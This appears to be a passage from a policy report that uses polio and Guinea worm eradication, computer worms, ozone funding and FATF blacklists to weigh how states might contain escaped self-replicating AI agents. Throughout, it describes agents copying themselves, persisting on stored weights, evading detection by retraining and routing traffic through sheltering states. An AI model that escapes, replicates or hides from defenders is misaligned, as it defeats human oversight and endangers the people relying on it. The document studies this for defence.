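In August 2003 political and religious leaders in several states of northern Nigeria told parents to refuse the polio vaccine, which they said contained HIV or drugs that cause infertility. Kano, where children had died in a Pfizer drug trial in 1996, held out the longest. It resumed vaccination in July 2004 with supplies from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Nigeria's wild polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 782 in 2004. Travellers carried the Nigerian virus to about 20 countries that had been free of polio.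 It paralysed nearly 500 people in Yemen and about 300 in Indonesia. The emergency vaccination campaigns cost more than $500 million. Nigeria's national government had supported vaccination throughout, so the weakest link was a few state governments inside a cooperating country.

Later the problem in Nigeria was that vaccinators could not reach some areas. The country had gone two years without a known case of wild polio when the virus turned up in 2016 in Borno, where the armed group Boko Haram controlled much of the countryside. Genetic analysis showed it had circulated there undetected for about five years. WHO did not declare Africa free of wild polio until 2020.

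Wild polio is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Distrust of vaccination in Pakistan has a basis, because in 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive there in its search for Osama bin Laden. In 2012, militant commanders in Pakistan's Waziristan region banned polio vaccination until American drone strikes stopped. A state sheltering self-replicating AI agents might seek similar leverage. In Afghanistan, the Taliban government halted house-to-house vaccination in 2024. Insecurity still keeps vaccination teams out of some areas. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) says that children in Bannu district, which had four of the 12 cases, missed vaccination because of it.

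Worldwide, wild polio fell to six cases in 2021 but rose to 99 in 2024. The latest figures are:

| Country | Wild polio cases in 2025 | Wild polio cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 50 by early November |
| Pakistan | 31 | 12 by 4 December |

The figures for 2025 come from Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026), which counted only 19 Afghan cases as late as 25 August. Afghanistan and Pakistan are reinfecting each other. Herriman (2026) reports that the virus in three cases from Pakistan's Khyber district is genetically linked to Afghanistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan could therefore do its full share and still not be rid of polio. The two governments do coordinate, and Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes a vaccination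 campaign due to run in both countries at once from 12 December, with a target of more than 45 million children in Pakistan alone.

The oral vaccine creates another difficulty because it contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from child to child where few are immune and, over many months, regain the ability to paralyse. Outbreaks of this vaccine-derived virus now occur well beyond the two endemic countries. In 2026 CIDRAP's *Quick takes*, a bulletin from the University of Minnesota, listed polio in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, probably vaccine-derived. Countries will therefore have to keep vaccinating for years after the last wild case, using an injected vaccine that contains no live virus. The saving that made smallpox eradication so profitable will come late for polio and be smaller.

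Funding has also become tighter. In October 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, said it faced a 40% cut in its 2026 budget. Donors pledged $1.9 billion that December, but its plan to 2029 was still about $440 million short.

### Guinea worm

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin, and sufferers who cool the wound in a pond release new larvae into the water. No vaccine or drug exists, so the campaign relies on filtering water, treating ponds and changing people's habits. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 human cases in 2025, down from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986. There had been one case in 2026 by late May.

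However, the same worm also infects animals, mostly dogs. Health officials have known since 2012 that dogs were spreading it, and in 2025 the affected countries found 684 infected animals, up from 664 in 2024. Cameroon had 445 of them. It had stopped transmission in 1997, and WHO certified it free of the disease in 2007, but about ten years later it found worms that had come from neighbouring Chad (The Carter Center, 2025). WHO declared the disease endemic in Cameroon again in April 2026. Intensive work during 2025 seems to be helping, because Cameroon found 88 infected animals in the first four months of 2026, compared with 250 a year earlier.

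The cost per case of eradicating Guinea worm is highest in the final stage, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017). When a man in Ethiopia developed Guinea worm disease in January 2026, investigators visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people and examined more than a thousand dogs and cats, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026). They found no other infection. The man had probably drunk from forest ponds that baboons also used. Genetic evidence shows that every endemic country is still missing some infections, and WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* says the work has been more complex and slower than expected.

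### Why only smallpox has gone

Political conditions for smallpox eradication were at least as bad as those for the later campaigns. Donors gave very little, and several of the last infected countries were at war. But smallpox was easy to see and had no animal hosts, and its vaccine worked after one dose and did not create new outbreaks. A few workers could find a case, vaccinate the people around it and leave, so they did not need a government able to reach every household every year.

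Willingness is necessary, as Kano showed, but it is not enough. Guinea worm persists in countries whose governments want to be rid of it, and health ministers have opened the annual programme reviews in five of the six. War and disorder explain part of the delay. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* lists lack of access in Mali, South Sudan and Sudan, along with animal infections, as the main remaining obstacles. Access is sometimes possible despite conflict. Mali eliminated trachoma, an eye disease, as a public health problem, including in the insecure regions where Guinea worm survives. In 1995 Jimmy Carter, the former American president, negotiated a ceasefire of nearly six months in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could get through.

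### How escaped agents differ from pathogens

Nobody has tried to eradicate a self-sustaining population of AI agents, so the following comparison is an inference from the history of disease eradication and experiments on AI replication.

| Feature | Smallpox | Escaped agents | Effect on elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Lasts for years after vaccination | A cleaned machine is open to attack until someone closes the flaw | Harder |
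| Change | One vaccine worked throughout | Agents can try new methods, and people can retrain them | Harder |
| Time to the next infection | About two weeks | Under an hour in tests, perhaps days on household devices | Harder |
| Stored copies | Two known laboratories | Any disk that holds the weights | Harder |
| Delivering protection | A worker visits each person | A manufacturer can update millions of devices remotely | Easier |
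| What a host must offer | A person without immunity | Memory, processing power, electricity and a network | Easier |

Barrett's formula gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. An agent's R₀ is the number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody deletes it, assuming that vulnerable machines are plentiful. If a patched machine counts as immune, the share of machines that owners would have to patch for the agents to die out is:

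| Rate of copying | If copies last ten days | If copies last one day |
|---|---|---|
| One new copy a week | 30% | None |
| One new copy a day | 90% | None |
| One new copy an hour | 99.6% | 96% |

The last row uses roughly the speed of Palisade's experiments on poorly defended servers, and real agents would probably be much slower. Still, no vaccination campaign has had to reach 99.6% of a population. Unlike doctors, who can do little to shorten a smallpox infection, defenders can shorten the life of a copy. At the middle speed in the table, deleting copies within a day would make patching unnecessary. This would require automated detection, because an agent that copied itself every hour could go through more than 300 generations in the two weeks that one generation of smallpox took.

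Patching also protects less well than vaccination, because each patch fixes only one flaw. The smallpox virus changed so little that a type of vaccine dating from the eighteenth century still worked when the disease was eradicated, whereas an agent blocked by a patch can look for another flaw. Defenders can search for the file of weights that copies of the same model share, but compressing or retraining the model changes that file, so this advantage might not last.

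Stored copies are the most lasting difference between smallpox and self-replicating AI agents. After the death in Birmingham, governments could lock up or destroy the remaining smallpox samples because they knew which laboratories had them. Nobody has a list of the disks that hold a published model, so the risk of a restart would remain even after every running copy was eliminated.

Remote patching is the greatest advantage that containing AI agents has over eradicating disease. Pakistan's vaccinators must visit tens of millions of children several times a year, while a manufacturer can update as many devices overnight without needing armed groups to grant access. Remote patching would largely solve the problem in Borno and Bannu, where officials wanted to protect people but could not reach them, but not the problem in Kano, because a government that wants to keep its agents can block the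 update. It also does not help with devices whose makers have gone out of business or never issue updates. These devices are the closest equivalent to the dogs and baboons that carry Guinea worm, since they can reinfect places that have already been cleared.

Remedies can do damage in computing too. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the missing patch, but it clogged networks as it spread. Governments might want to send AI agents to hunt escaped ones. If those agents could copy themselves, they could spread and cause harm themselves, as vaccine-derived polio does.

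### Elimination or permanent control

Economists have good reasons to favour eradicating diseases. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* describes an analysis that found eradicating polio better than controlling it forever in countries that use the oral vaccine, provided that eradication was feasible in a reasonable time. At the time, many people doubted that India could ever stop transmission, but it had its last case of wild polio in 2011.

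The main reason for finishing is much weaker with agents, because countries could never stop guarding against them. Suppose that agents replace the disease in the earlier example and C is the last country to clear them. Afterwards, C must spend $8 million a year watching for a restart, and A and B can cut their annual spending only from $50 million to $45 million each. With the cheaper campaign, elimination now costs C a total of $310 million instead of $150 million, while living with the agents still costs it $200 million. A and B together gain the equivalent of $200 million, compared with $2 billion from ending the disease. Elimination is still worth $90 million to the three countries combined, but C will not do it for its own sake. With the more expensive campaign, C loses $260 million by eliminating the agents, which is more than A and B gain, so permanent control is better even for the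 group.

The most persistent computer worms have also been permanently controlled rather than eradicated. Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it used, and infected millions of machines. Security companies worked with internet registries in more than 100 countries to block the addresses its creators could use to send it instructions. Six years later, about a million machines were still infected, but the worm did little harm. Much of the work of controlling AI agents would be similar, and governments and companies already pay for patching and monitoring to protect against ordinary criminals. The extra cost of guarding against agents may therefore be smaller than the total cost suggests.

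The case for control depends on the agents not getting much better at spreading. Conficker could not improve without its creators, but agents in a refuge might learn to spread faster than other countries could remove them. If that seemed likely, elimination would be worth far more than the saving in annual costs, and governments would have reason to pay for it even though it might not last. They would also do well to eliminate each new outbreak while it is small, as countries free of measles do when a traveller brings it in, because a few dozen copies on known servers are much easier to remove than a population that has had months to scatter.

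Aiming for control also weakens the bargaining position of a state that shelters agents. In the disease example, A and B would rationally pay up to $2 billion for C's cooperation, but in the agent example no more than $200 million. C could still demand payment for cleaning up, but no longer for ending the whole problem.

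## Building capacity in weak states and paying reluctant ones

Governments can make containment cheaper for a weak state by supplying training, equipment and staff, or they can pay a reluctant state to contain agents. Either remedy can raise the lowest contribution, but the right choice depends on why that contribution is low. The three-country game shows how much money governments can waste by choosing the wrong one.

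Raising the common level from 1 to 5 is worth 20 to A and 12 to B, so together they could spend up to 32 on it. Suppose the third country is D instead of C. D values containment at 6, as B does, but has six times B's costs, so it also chooses 1. If D had to reach 5 with its present police and equipment, it would be 48 worse off, more than A and B could afford to compensate. But if training cut D's costs by four-fifths, D would choose 5 without any payment and end up 12 better off. A and B would gain as long as the training cost them less than 32.

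C has normal costs but gains little from containment. Halving its costs would raise its preferred level only to 2, whereas a payment slightly above 8 would cover its loss from going to 5. If C profited from the agents, reducing the cost of clean-up would change nothing, because C would not want to clean up even if it were free.

Aid to B would also be wasted, since everyone in this game knows that B is not the country limiting the level. Such aid could still help if countries were unsure of one another's costs, because in Barbieri and Malueg's model, lowering any country's expected costs benefits all of them.

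### What to offer a reluctant state

Any payment between 8 and 32 could leave all three countries better off, but its form also matters. If A and B gave C 10 in advance, C would keep the money and leave its effort at 1, because the gift would not change C's cost or benefit from an extra unit of effort. A and B have to make the payment depend on results or do the extra work in C themselves.

| Offer to C | Resulting level | Cost to A and B | C's gain |
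|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in advance | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 if the level reaches 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 for each unit above 1 | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| A and B do the extra work, at C's costs | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| A and B do the extra work, at half C's costs | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A single payment for reaching 5 is cheaper than a price per unit, but C gets nothing if it stops at 4. This is a serious drawback when success is uncertain, as it would be with elimination. Suppose C did all the work for level 5 but had only an even chance of reaching it, and otherwise stayed at 1. Its average loss before any payment would be 10, so A and B would have to promise it at least 20 for success. A price per unit suits suppression better because it rewards partial progress.

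If everyone has the same costs, A and B spend more by doing C's work themselves than by compensating C for doing it, because C then benefits without contributing. Doing the work themselves is cheaper when they can do it for less than two-thirds of what it would cost C. Foreign specialists may well be that much better at tracing agents, but they are unlikely to be better at finding the owner of a television box in a town where they do not speak the language.

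### Money or help in kind

Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, show that when a good is weakest-link, a rich country that cares only about itself can gain by giving money to a poor one, because its own contribution is useless unless the poor country matches it. When a good is best-shot, the rich country does better to keep the money and produce the good at home. A donor might therefore develop patches itself and share them for free, but pay another country to install them.

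Economists usually prefer aid in money to aid in kind, since recipients know what they need. Vicary and Sandler compared the two for weakest-link goods in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002). According to Lei, Tucker and Vesely's *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (2007), they found that if both countries produce the good equally efficiently, money can leave one of them better off than aid in kind would, without leaving the other worse off.

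Lei and colleagues use a simpler version of the model, in which each country wants to spend a fixed share of its wealth on the public good. Suppose this share is two-thirds and the two countries' combined wealth is 100. The rich country then gives money only if the poor one has less than 40, and gives just enough to bring it up to 40.

| Poor country's wealth | Aid | Poor country's own spending on the good | Level of the good |
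|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | None | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 17.5 | 22.5 in money | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 17.5 | 22.5 in kind | 4.2 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 30 in money | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 30 in kind | 0 | 30 |

The form of the aid does not change the outcome for the country with 17.5. When donors supply the good directly, the government cuts its own spending from 11.7 to 4.2 and spends the savings on something else. A country with only 10 cannot cut its own spending enough to undo the donor's choice, because that spending cannot fall below zero. In that case, aid in kind produces more of the good.

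The researchers tested this with 140 students in Christchurch, New Zealand, who played in pairs for 30 rounds. The "rich" player in each pair could give some of their wealth to the "poor" one before both decided how much to contribute. In theory, every version of the game should have reached a level of 3. The averages for the last 20 rounds were:

| Starting wealth | Money only | Help in kind only | Either allowed |
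|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.36 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

Money worked better between players of similar wealth, mainly because they wasted less on contributions that the other player did not match. Help in kind worked better between very unequal players, because poor players who received money spent too much of it on themselves. The states least able to remove agents are probably much poorer than the donors, so the result for very unequal players is more relevant. But donors in the experiment could not attach conditions to their gifts. A payment that depended on results would directly address the problem of recipients spending too much on themselves.

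Another reason to give help in kind is that it can lead recipients to sort themselves, as Currie and Gahvari discuss in a survey of domestic welfare programmes. This could help donors distinguish unable states from those that only pretend to be. A government that wants to remove agents can use technicians, while one that wants money will find them a nuisance. However, a willing government might also refuse technicians for fear of spying.

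In-kind help also has to be hard to divert. *Optimal transfer policies* argues that recipients tend to use a gift as the donor intended if reselling it is costly, which matters when nobody can enforce an agreement. Staff time is hard to resell, but servers with powerful chips, sent to help a country detect agents, would be easy to resell and could end up running agents.

### What a weak state would need

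A country that wants to remove escaped agents needs an incident response team to receive warnings from abroad and identify the machines involved. Hosting companies and data centres have to keep records of who rents their chips, so that the team can trace a copy of an agent to a customer and look for other copies. Officials need legal power to order a shutdown at short notice, with any appeal afterwards. Internet providers need a way to disconnect infected household devices, and someone has to replace the devices that nobody can repair.

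The slowest part of this chain may matter more than the average quality of the rest. If copies double about every five days, a country must remove each one within about a week, on average, to stop their number growing. Suppose a response team takes one day to process a warning, three to find the machine and five more to get a court order. Copies then last nine days and multiply. If a new law cuts the last step to one day, copies last five days and die out unless more arrive. Sending the team more analysts would help much less than changing the law. Foreign donors can help draft the law, but the country has to pass it.

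Replacing devices is expensive but not prohibitively so. At $40 each, new boxes for all 1.3 million households in the XCPE botnet would cost $52 million. Donors would also have to collect the old boxes, or people might plug them in again in another room.

Kanbur, Sandler and Morrison (1999) argue that technical assistance has a poor record of building capacity, particularly in countries that had little to begin with. Donors often chose assistance that suited their own projects and spent much of the money on consultants from their own countries. Kanbur et al. propose that donors instead pay into a common fund for the recipient's own plan, and decide how much to give based on how good they think the plan is. They admit that some governments cannot yet manage such a fund. Those governments would probably also need the most help containing AI agents, so donors might have to begin by sending specialists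 and hand over control gradually.

### How quickly countries cleaned up Conficker

The Conficker worm provides unusually good evidence on how fast countries clean infected machines. These machines kept contacting addresses that defenders had taken over, and the defenders recorded the contacts. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to track infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. The worm's creators had abandoned it, so infections fell mostly because people cleaned or replaced their computers.

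At its peak, the worm's measured infection rate ranged from about 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in the slowest and by more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, the number of infected machines halved in about a year and a half.

That would be far too slow against self-replicating agents. The decline in Conficker corresponds to k − r in the earlier model, the rate at which removals exceed new copies, and the median is about 0.0013 a day. At that rate, with 100 copies arriving daily from a refuge, the population would settle at about 78,000, compared with 1,000 in the main example. However, Conficker was harmless by then, and owners would presumably act faster against a threat they noticed.

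Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said they had passed on the Conficker data, so providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer did anything. If so, ignoring it was probably a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records.

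General conditions explained much more. Countries with low scores for digital development had 2.2 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with high scores. Countries where unlicensed software was common had 5.5 times as many as those where it was rare. Together, the two factors explained 78% of the variation. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. The researchers therefore recommend helping countries develop digital skills and delivering security updates to every machine, licensed or not.

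These correlations do not prove that aid would reduce infections, and they relate more to how many machines the worm infected than to how fast people cleaned them. Still, they suggest that a donor might do more good by persuading a software company to update unlicensed copies of its software than by paying for a call centre. In one encouraging case, Finland's authorities, telephone regulator and internet providers have worked together on notification and clean-up since 2005, and the country has had low infection rates for years.

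Later evidence suggests that the power to disconnect devices matters more than warnings. In a trial published in 2019, Orçun Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose household devices were infected with the Mirai worm. When the provider cut off customers' normal internet access until they dealt with the problem, 92% of infections were gone within two weeks. Emailing customers had no measurable effect compared with doing nothing. Most infections disappeared even without a warning, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. A restart would not remove agents that had saved themselves to a disk.

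Infections on neglected devices also won't necessarily disappear over time. Mozi, another botnet of household devices, lost its controllers in 2023, but much of it was still active nearly two years later.

Evaluations of cyber capacity programmes tend to count the people trained, the laws drafted and the response teams set up rather than measure results. Researchers at Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre compared several dozen countries and found that internet users have fewer security problems where national capacity is higher. But in such comparisons it is hard to separate the effect of a programme from the other advantages of a well-run country. A donor could check whether its help worked by measuring how long infected machines stay online before and after the programme.

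### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of paying reluctant countries to provide a global public good. It required governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators and foams. Ozone protection is a summation good, because a tonne of CFCs does similar damage wherever it escapes, so the treaty is evidence about side payments but not about weakest-link cooperation. Even so, growing production in China and India could have undone much of what other countries achieved, and neither would join without financial help.

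In 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. They offered $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion, and in 2023 they agreed on a budget of $965 million for the following three years.

The Fund pays only the extra cost of complying, such as the difference between replacing a factory's equipment and leaving it alone. Its committee has equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries. At first it mostly financed individual projects, but from the late 1990s it increasingly paid governments in instalments for meeting national limits. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production over about a decade. Developing countries ended nearly all production and use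 of CFCs by the 2010 deadline. Both the payments and the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it contributed to this.

The success did not last everywhere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Paying to close known factories had not prevented others from starting up, but scientists could detect them by measuring the atmosphere, without inspections in China.

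### Dismantling Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread over four new states that could barely afford to guard them. The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a programme to help, which cost roughly $400 million a year. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles.

Much of this help was in kind. American contractors supplied cranes, cutting equipment and labour, so the United States could watch the missiles being cut up instead of trusting a government to spend money properly. In Russia, the programme mainly built capacity, because the Russian government wanted to dismantle many of the weapons anyway under arms control treaties.

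Ukraine was more reluctant. It had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads and wanted compensation for giving them up. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukrainian power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling. Exchanging warheads for fuel in stages limited what each side could lose if the other stopped delivering. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

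The United States spent some of the money badly. It paid about $95 million for a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. Russia later became richer and less willing to admit American inspectors, and it let the main agreement expire in 2013.

Ukraine also received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A state that gives up something valuable in return for a promise has little leverage once the other side has what it wants. A state that sheltered agents would keep more leverage, because it could let them return if the payments stopped. For the same reason, the donors would have to keep paying indefinitely.

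### How donors might fail one another

Every donor would like another donor to pay. Suppose C asks for a payment of 9 to go to level 5. If A pays all of it, A gains 11 and B gains 12. If B pays all of it, B gains 3 and A gains 20. Each would rather pay than see the deal fail, but each has a reason to wait for the other, and C gets no offer while they wait.

Arce and Sandler analyse a similar situation in one of their weaker-link examples. Each of two countries can contribute one unit or nothing. If only one contributes, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both contribute, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets nothing. If each decides independently, with an even chance of contributing, they average 1.5, because a quarter of the time neither contributes. An institution could instead draw lots and tell one of them to contribute. Neither would gain by disobeying, and the average would rise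 to 2. Arce and Sandler favour such institutions because they need no power to punish and take little independence from countries.

The Multilateral Fund serves the same purpose without a lottery by using a fixed scale, based on the one for the United Nations budget, to set how much each country is supposed to give. The scale does not guarantee payment, as the smallpox programme's struggle for donations shows.

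### Holding out for more

If several states are reluctant, each has a reason to be the last to agree. Suppose there are three states like C, and A and B gain their 32 only if all three reach level 5. Paying each state 9 would cost 27, so the deal is worthwhile. But if A and B paid two of them in advance, the third could ask for almost 32, because A and B could not recover the 18 they had already spent. They could end up paying nearly 50 in total for a gain of 32.

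Donors could avoid this by using a published formula, such as the Multilateral Fund's rule of paying only extra costs. They could then refuse to pay one country more without arguing about its circumstances. This is probably a better defence than paying nobody until all three have complied, which would let any one of them block the others' payments by not complying.

A country's best protection against overpaying for another's cooperation is an acceptable alternative to a deal, so money it spends on suppression at home also lowers the price of that cooperation. The inner wall that Brooks imagined on Hirshleifer's island similarly limits what its owner should pay his neighbour for a higher dike. Suppose that by patching and monitoring their own networks, A could obtain 15 of the 20 it would gain from C's cooperation, and B 8 of its 12. Together they would then pay C no more than 9, and since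 C needs at least 8, at most 1 would be left to bargain over.

### Paying for a threat that the recipient created

Paying people to remove something can encourage them to make more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories that made a refrigerant could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that strongly warms the climate. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, although capturing the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories appear to have produced extra waste gas so they could be paid to destroy it, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

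Agents would be even easier to produce. At the rental prices given earlier, a copy of a small model costs $24–48 a day to run, so a government that received $100 for each copy it deleted could profit by starting new copies and deleting them the same day. Donors should never pay by the number of copies removed. They could instead pay states for keeping the number of copies low, replacing devices or passing a shutdown law. A state can't fake any of these just by starting more agents.

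Payments would also need a cut-off date. The Multilateral Fund refused to pay for converting factories that companies had equipped to use ozone-depleting chemicals after July 1995, which removed the incentive to build such factories for the compensation. A similar rule could exclude machines that a country connected to the internet without basic security after a certain date. The rule would not deter a state from sheltering agents to start negotiations. Donors can reduce that temptation by paying every state that meets the same standard, including those that never had an agent, but this costs more.

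### Effort that nobody can verify

A donor that pays for results must be able to verify them. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and instruments could detect CFCs in the air over the Pacific, but no comparable instrument can count copies of an agent on private machines. A government that had not looked for copies might honestly report that it had none.

Other countries could estimate how many copies a refuge holds by counting the attacks that reach them. In the model of one refuge, 10,000 copies send out 100 new ones a day, so if arrivals fell to 10 a day, the refuge would probably hold about 1,000. This estimate would be rough because agents can route their traffic through third countries or refrain from attacking. With the government's consent, inspectors could also place harmless test programs on a random sample of machines and record how long the authorities took to remove them.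 This would measure the government's effort directly, though a government that knew what the test programs looked like could search for those and ignore the real agents.

Both methods measure suppression better than they confirm elimination, so a contract that paid for a low and falling number of arrivals would be easier to enforce than one that paid for zero copies.

### Aid that replaces local effort

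The government in the earlier example received 22.5 in aid and cut its own containment spending by 7.5, so a third of the aid added nothing to containment. The problem can be worse for summation goods. In a 2002 monograph on regional public goods, Arce and Sandler explain that if an international body finances such a good with money from countries that already contribute to it, those countries may cut their own contributions by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. This does not happen if the money comes from other sources, such as charitable foundations, or if the body spends it in a country that can produce the good more cheaply.

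With a weakest-link good, aid to the lowest contributor still raises the overall level of protection, even if local effort falls somewhat. Donors can limit the loss by requiring the recipient to maintain its existing budget, or by paying for things it would not have bought itself. Neither safeguard is fully reliable. American critics of the Nunn-Lugar programme complained that every dollar it saved Russia on dismantling old missiles was available for building new ones.

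Such conditions are harder to enforce than to write. Jayaraman and Kanbur point to the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which a donor that cares about the recipient cannot bring itself to withdraw help, and the recipient knows this. They suggest the problem may be even worse when donors act out of self-interest. If C broke its promise and A stopped paying, the level would fall back to 1 and A would lose the 20 it had gained, so C might expect A to keep paying. Small, frequent instalments make A's threat to stop more believable, because A can withhold one without abandoning the whole arrangement.

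A state that profits from agents would be the hardest to pay. In the earlier example of such a state, reaching the best common level would leave C 16 worse off and A and B 40 better off, so A and B could afford to pay C to cooperate. But they would be making yearly payments to a government that had knowingly endangered them, and they could not be certain of getting what they paid for. Their voters might well object. A government that ruled out payment would instead need a penalty that would leave C more than 16 worse off if it refused to cooperate.

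## How anti-money-laundering blacklists press non-cooperating jurisdictions

Since 2000, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, has published lists of countries and territories whose controls against money laundering fall short. Most of the penalty for being listed comes from banks and investors that treat the jurisdiction as risky, since FATF itself cannot fine a country or freeze its assets. Some listed jurisdictions were profiting from their weak controls, so FATF's record is evidence of how listing affects states that training alone would not have persuaded to change.

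### Why launderers look for the laxest jurisdiction

Launderers disguise the origin of criminal proceeds so that criminals can spend them safely. They might pay cash into a bank account, move the money through companies in several countries and buy a house in the last one. They need only one country where nobody asks who owns the money, because banks after that point see a transfer from a company with an ordinary name. FATF's page on its listing process, *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, describes global safeguards as "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures".

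A jurisdiction may earn a good deal from having the laxest rules. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, licensed about 400 offshore banks in the 1990s, most of which had only a shared mailbox there. A senior official at Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion of Russian money passed through them in 1998.

Serving launderers becomes more profitable as competitors leave the business. Suppose launderers move $10 billion a year, pay 1% in fees and divide the money equally among ten lax jurisdictions, so that each earns $10 million. If nine tighten their rules, the tenth could earn up to $100 million. The last lax jurisdiction is therefore rewarded for staying lax, unlike the owner of the lowest dike on Hirshleifer's island, who was flooded along with everyone else. A country that rented servers to escaped agents would have the same incentive.

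FATF's description is a little too strong, and money laundering is closer to a weaker-link problem. Most launderers eventually want to spend their money in rich countries, where good controls can still catch some of them. The laxest jurisdictions also depend on links to foreign banks, which those banks can withhold. Nauru's banks could move dollars only through correspondent accounts, which are accounts that a bank holds at a foreign bank to make payments abroad. In December 1999 several large banks stopped handling dollar transfers involving Nauru, and its banks became much less useful.

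### The list of 2000 to 2006

FATF's first blacklist named "non-cooperative countries and territories". In February 2000 it published 25 criteria, such as excessive bank secrecy and refusal to help foreign investigators, and it went on to review 47 jurisdictions against them. That June it listed 15, including Nauru, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Israel and Russia. It added eight in 2001.

All 23 blacklisted jurisdictions eventually changed their laws enough to leave the list. Russia did so in 2002 and joined FATF the following year. FATF called for countermeasures (restrictions on business with the country) against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Ukraine amended its laws within about two months. Myanmar was the last to leave the list, in October 2006.

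The list was effective but hard to defend. FATF had applied the criteria only to non-members, who had no part in writing them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, to which most of the listed countries belonged, disliked the coercion and wanted a cooperative process that treated all countries alike. FATF stopped adding names after 2001 and built a new assessment system that also covers its own members.

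### From evaluation to blacklist

The present system is based on FATF's 40 Recommendations. They require countries to criminalize money laundering, make banks verify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and be able to find out who ultimately owns a company. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to these standards, either as FATF members or through regional bodies.

In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries examine a jurisdiction's laws, visit it and publish two sets of ratings. They grade its laws and institutions against each Recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant. They also rate its effectiveness, from low to high, on 11 outcomes, such as whether the police investigate launderers and confiscate their money. FATF (2022), the rulebook for the current round, sets a six-year cycle and gives countries three years to correct the problems assessors find.

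Jurisdictions with very poor ratings are referred to a separate review group. In the previous round, 20 poor grades on the Recommendations were enough for referral, and FATF has since lowered the number to 15. Poor grades on three of six core Recommendations are also enough, as are low grades on six of the 11 outcomes. A member or regional body can nominate a jurisdiction because of a specific threat, and FATF also reviews jurisdictions that refuse to take part in evaluations.

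A jurisdiction referred for its ratings normally has a year to improve before FATF names it. If it does too little, FATF draws up an action plan with it and asks for a commitment from senior politicians. FATF then puts the jurisdiction under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, received its evaluation in December 2024 and joined the list in June 2026.

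Reviewers then follow the listed jurisdiction's progress at FATF's plenary meetings, held every February, June and October. Once its reform plan is substantially complete, a team visits to check that the reforms are working and that politicians still support them. If the visit confirms both, the plenary removes the jurisdiction from the list. Côte d'Ivoire took two years to get from listing to removal, Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four.

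FATF keeps its black list for the most serious cases. It asks all countries to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and payments, when dealing with listed countries, and in the worst cases it also asks for countermeasures. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) asks countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and limit other business with North Koreans.

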